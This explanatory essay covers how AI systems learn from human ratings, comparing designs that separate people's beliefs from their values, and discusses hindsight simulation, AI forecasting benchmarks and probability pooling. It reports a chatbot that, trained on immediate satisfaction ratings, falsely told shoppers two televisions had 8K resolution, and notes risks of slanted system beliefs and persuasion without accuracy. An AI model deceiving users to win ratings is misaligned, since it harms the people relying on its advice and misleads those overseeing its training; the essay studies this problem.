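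Another remedy is to correct raters' beliefs before they give any ratings. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system currently does. They warn that a developer who shows only flattering examples is manipulating the raters. Accurate beliefs don't guarantee better training. In their simulations, when half of a robot's moves were random, raters who knew this produced better behaviour than raters who assumed perfect control, but the raters who assumed perfect control produced better behaviour when a tenth of the moves were random.

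In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) remove the need for raters to predict anything. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated result of following the system's advice before they give a rating. In one test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Buying a suitable product at the lowest available price scored 1, buying nothing 0, and buying an unsuitable product −1.

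When ratings were collected straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' results fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. When ratings were collected after the simulated purchase, both satisfaction and results improved. Liang and colleagues also found improvements in a study with human participants.

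The method resembles two-stage aggregation. If u(s) is the rater's utility for a result s, an ordinary rating reflects Σₛ b(s)u(s), where b(s) is the probability the rater gives s after talking to the chatbot. Rating simulated results replaces b with the probabilities of a separate model of the world. That model can be wrong, but misleading the rater doesn't improve the chatbot's rating as long as its answers don't influence the simulation.

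By 2026, researchers had good evidence that raters' mistakes affect what a system learns, but they had done little to test the remedies on systems as large as those people use. Liang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and relied mostly on simulated raters. Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for using a large AI model to represent a rater's beliefs.

### Four designs for the same decision

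The transport plan shows how much depends on where a system gets its beliefs. Suppose the people who care about air value cleaner air at 1 and dirtier air at −1, and the people who care about cost value the plan at −1 whatever it does to the air. The 40 misinformed people have a credence of 0.1 that the plan cleans the air, and the other 60 have a credence of 0.9. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.4 if the plan cleans the air and −1 if it dirties it. If P is the group's probability of cleaner air, the plan scores

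0.4P − (1 − P) = 1.4P − 1

The group should therefore adopt it if P is above about 0.71.

| Design | Source of beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from pooled preferences | Each rater's own beliefs, hidden in the vote | Reject, by 70 votes to 30 |
| Pool credences and values separately | Average credence of 0.58 | Reject, with a score of −0.19 |
| Use the AI's evidence and people's values | AI's probability, say 0.95 | Adopt, with a score of 0.33 |
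| Ask what people would want if better informed | AI's prediction of their informed wishes | Adopt, by 70 to 30, if only the false belief changes |

The plan still fails if the group separates beliefs from values but then averages the false beliefs with the true ones. Separating them does help, because the 30 people who care about cost know the facts about the air, but you can't tell this from their votes. Without these people, the average credence in cleaner air would be 0.44. Geometric pooling raises the full group's probability only to 0.61. Multiplication would make the group almost certain of cleaner air, but it assumes that people's evidence is independent. If the 40 had all heard one rumour and the other 60 had all read one report, the group would have only one 0.1 and one 0.9 to combine, which give 0.5 from an even prior.

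The group could also treat the AI's probability as one opinion in the pool. If the AI's probability gets a weight of about 0.36 and the people's average gets the rest, the pooled probability reaches the threshold of 0.71. The people's beliefs then act as a check on the system, but some of their error remains. A system that followed Critch's rule would instead shift influence over values towards whoever had predicted the air readings best.

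### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed the fourth design in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. He imagined someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, that person wants box B. He wanted a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes converge.

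If the only change is that 40 people learn what the plan does, the system predicts 70 votes for it. But extrapolation can change values as well as beliefs. If learning how the city would pay for the plan makes 25 of the 70 put cost first, the plan has only 45 supporters. Others might come to care more about the air after learning what it does to children's lungs. The answer depends on which facts the system supplies and how far it extrapolates. The system may also find no convergence, since even in the simplest case 30 people still object to the cost.

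The prediction is also hard to check. A forecast of air quality can eventually be compared with air readings, but there is no way to measure what a whole population would have wanted after years of reflection. If the prediction is only about what residents would want if they knew a little more, the city could test it by giving a random sample of them the relevant evidence and comparing their votes with the prediction. A citizens' assembly similarly gives a sample of residents evidence before they vote, but doesn't involve a prediction.

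### How good the AI's forecasts are

Relying on the AI for facts makes sense only if it judges them better than the group does. By the middle of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. In early results on questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

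The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not changed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the baseline is a problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

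In a live contest from January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference small enough to be chance. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Pooling the forecasts of two to ten of the strongest bots improved accuracy, but adding many weaker ones reduced it. AI forecasters have probably improved since then, because newer models have replaced those behind the bots.

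These results don't settle how well a system would judge the transport plan. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that came with a market price. As of August 2026, none of the human or AI forecasters had reliably beaten the price they were given, and 442 had scored worse. A city deciding on a transport plan usually has no such price to copy. Like futarchy, it also needs an estimate of what the plan would cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the systems' accuracy extends to vaguer, longer-range questions.

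### Correcting the facts and controlling them

The best argument for separation is that it makes errors easier to correct. If the city first gives the plan a 0.6 chance of cleaning the air and a trial then raises this to 0.9, the score changes from −0.16 to 0.26 without anyone having to collect new ratings. With pooled preferences, the developers would have to find the raters whose votes depended on the old belief and ask them again, or train on new votes and hope that these outweighed the old ones.

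Separation also lets anyone see the value judgments in the calculation, which gives each person equal weight and treats the extra cost as being as bad for one person as dirty air is for another. The 30 people who care about cost can challenge that comparison, whereas with only a reward score of −0.85 they would have no such specific assumption to dispute. If they convinced the city that the cost was 2.5 times as bad for them, the group's utility for cleaner air at the higher cost would be (70 − 75)/100 = −0.05, and the plan would fail even if it were certain to clean the air.

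The drawback is that an error in the system's beliefs affects everyone's interests at once. If the system assigns a probability of 0.95 to the air staying clean and the plan dirties it, the 70 people who wanted clean air get the result they most feared, and the 40 whose votes would have stopped the plan were right. When raters make different errors, those errors may partly cancel out, but a single system used by hundreds of cities can make the same mistake in all of them.

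The beliefs may also be slanted. Suppose the system's honest probability is 0.75, which gives the plan a score of 0.05. A car company that controls the system could bring the score down to −0.02 by lowering the probability only to 0.70. The change would be very hard to detect from one decision, and a good record on thousands of public questions wouldn't rule it out, because the company could leave those answers unchanged. Whoever controls the system's beliefs could then control the decision without changing anyone's values. Even an honest developer has to choose which errors the system should try hardest to avoid, as in the problem of inductive risk.

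A city can limit this power by getting probabilities from several systems with different owners and publishing them alongside the 0.71 threshold. If the figures range from 0.85 to 0.95, the disagreement makes no difference. If they range from 0.65 to 0.80, the choice of system determines the decision.

People may still object to being overruled, even by a system that is right. Seventy of the 100 voted against the plan, and adopting it implies that 40 of them have misunderstood their own interests. They never agreed to let the system judge that. Nehring's distinction between investors and trustees only partly answers this objection, because residents are both.

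The city could show everyone the evidence and hold a second vote instead of overruling the first. If all 40 changed their minds, the plan would win by 70 to 30 with the voters' consent. If they didn't, the city would learn either that the evidence was unconvincing or that the 40 had another objection. But this depends on the evidence being presented honestly. The model that Wen and colleagues studied became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, so a change of mind after talking to an AI doesn't prove that someone is better informed.

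A second vote also works better when people's values change with their beliefs. Some of the 30 may put cost first only because they think the air is already safe. A system that recorded their values before they saw the health evidence would treat this belief as a fixed preference. The city should therefore share the evidence before asking about values, and ask again when important new evidence arrives.

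### One distribution for beliefs and goals

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the choice between these designs by using one set of probabilities as both an agent's beliefs and its goals. They want to describe how a neural network could be made up of smaller agents with different tendencies. A language model acts by choosing its next word according to its own predictions, and training rewards it for giving high probability to the text that appears. Lee and colleagues therefore define an agent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives that outcome.

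If a group acts according to probabilities P, member i's welfare is

Σₒ P(o) · log pᵢ(o)

where pᵢ(o) is the member's own probability for outcome o. The member benefits from joining if this is higher than it would be with the member's own probabilities in place of P.

Suppose Mara and Jon choose their holidays this way. Both strongly favour a lake, but Mara is also somewhat drawn to the mountains and Jon to the seaside.

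| | Lake | Mountains | Seaside | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
| Jon alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.56 |
| Geometric pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 |

The linear pool makes both worse off because it assigns a 5 percent probability to an outcome that each of them almost rules out. The geometric pool puts most of its probability on the lake, so both gain.

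Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making at least one worse off. A member's gain from joining any pool equals the entropy of their own probabilities, minus both the entropy of the pool and the relative entropy of the pool from the member's probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. Averaging different sets of probabilities always produces a set with higher entropy than the originals have on average, and relative entropy is never negative. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore below zero, so at least one member is worse off.

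With only two outcomes, the geometric pool can't benefit everyone either. A member gains only if the pool gives the outcome they favour a higher probability than they do. If one member gives an outcome 0.6 and another gives it 0.8, the equal-weight geometric pool is 0.71, so the first gains and the second loses. If the two favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, the geometric pool can benefit every member, as it does Mara and Jon, but for some groups no set of positive weights makes everyone better off.

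These results don't show that a city should pool its residents' beliefs geometrically. The 40 misinformed residents assign a probability of 0.9 to dirtier air under the plan because they fear that outcome. If their probabilities were also their goals, they would count as wanting dirtier air. A city that used this measure couldn't distinguish the false belief it should correct from the values it should respect.

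Lee and colleagues also consider a more general version in which welfare and beliefs are separate, but there the meaning of a gain depends on how the pool is used. Suppose two people each dread the outcome the other hopes for, and each is 90 percent sure that the outcome they dread will happen. Either pool gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5, so both people count as better off. They have reason to be pleased if the group will choose between the outcomes by tossing a coin. But if the pool is only a forecast, they have become more hopeful while their chances have stayed the same.
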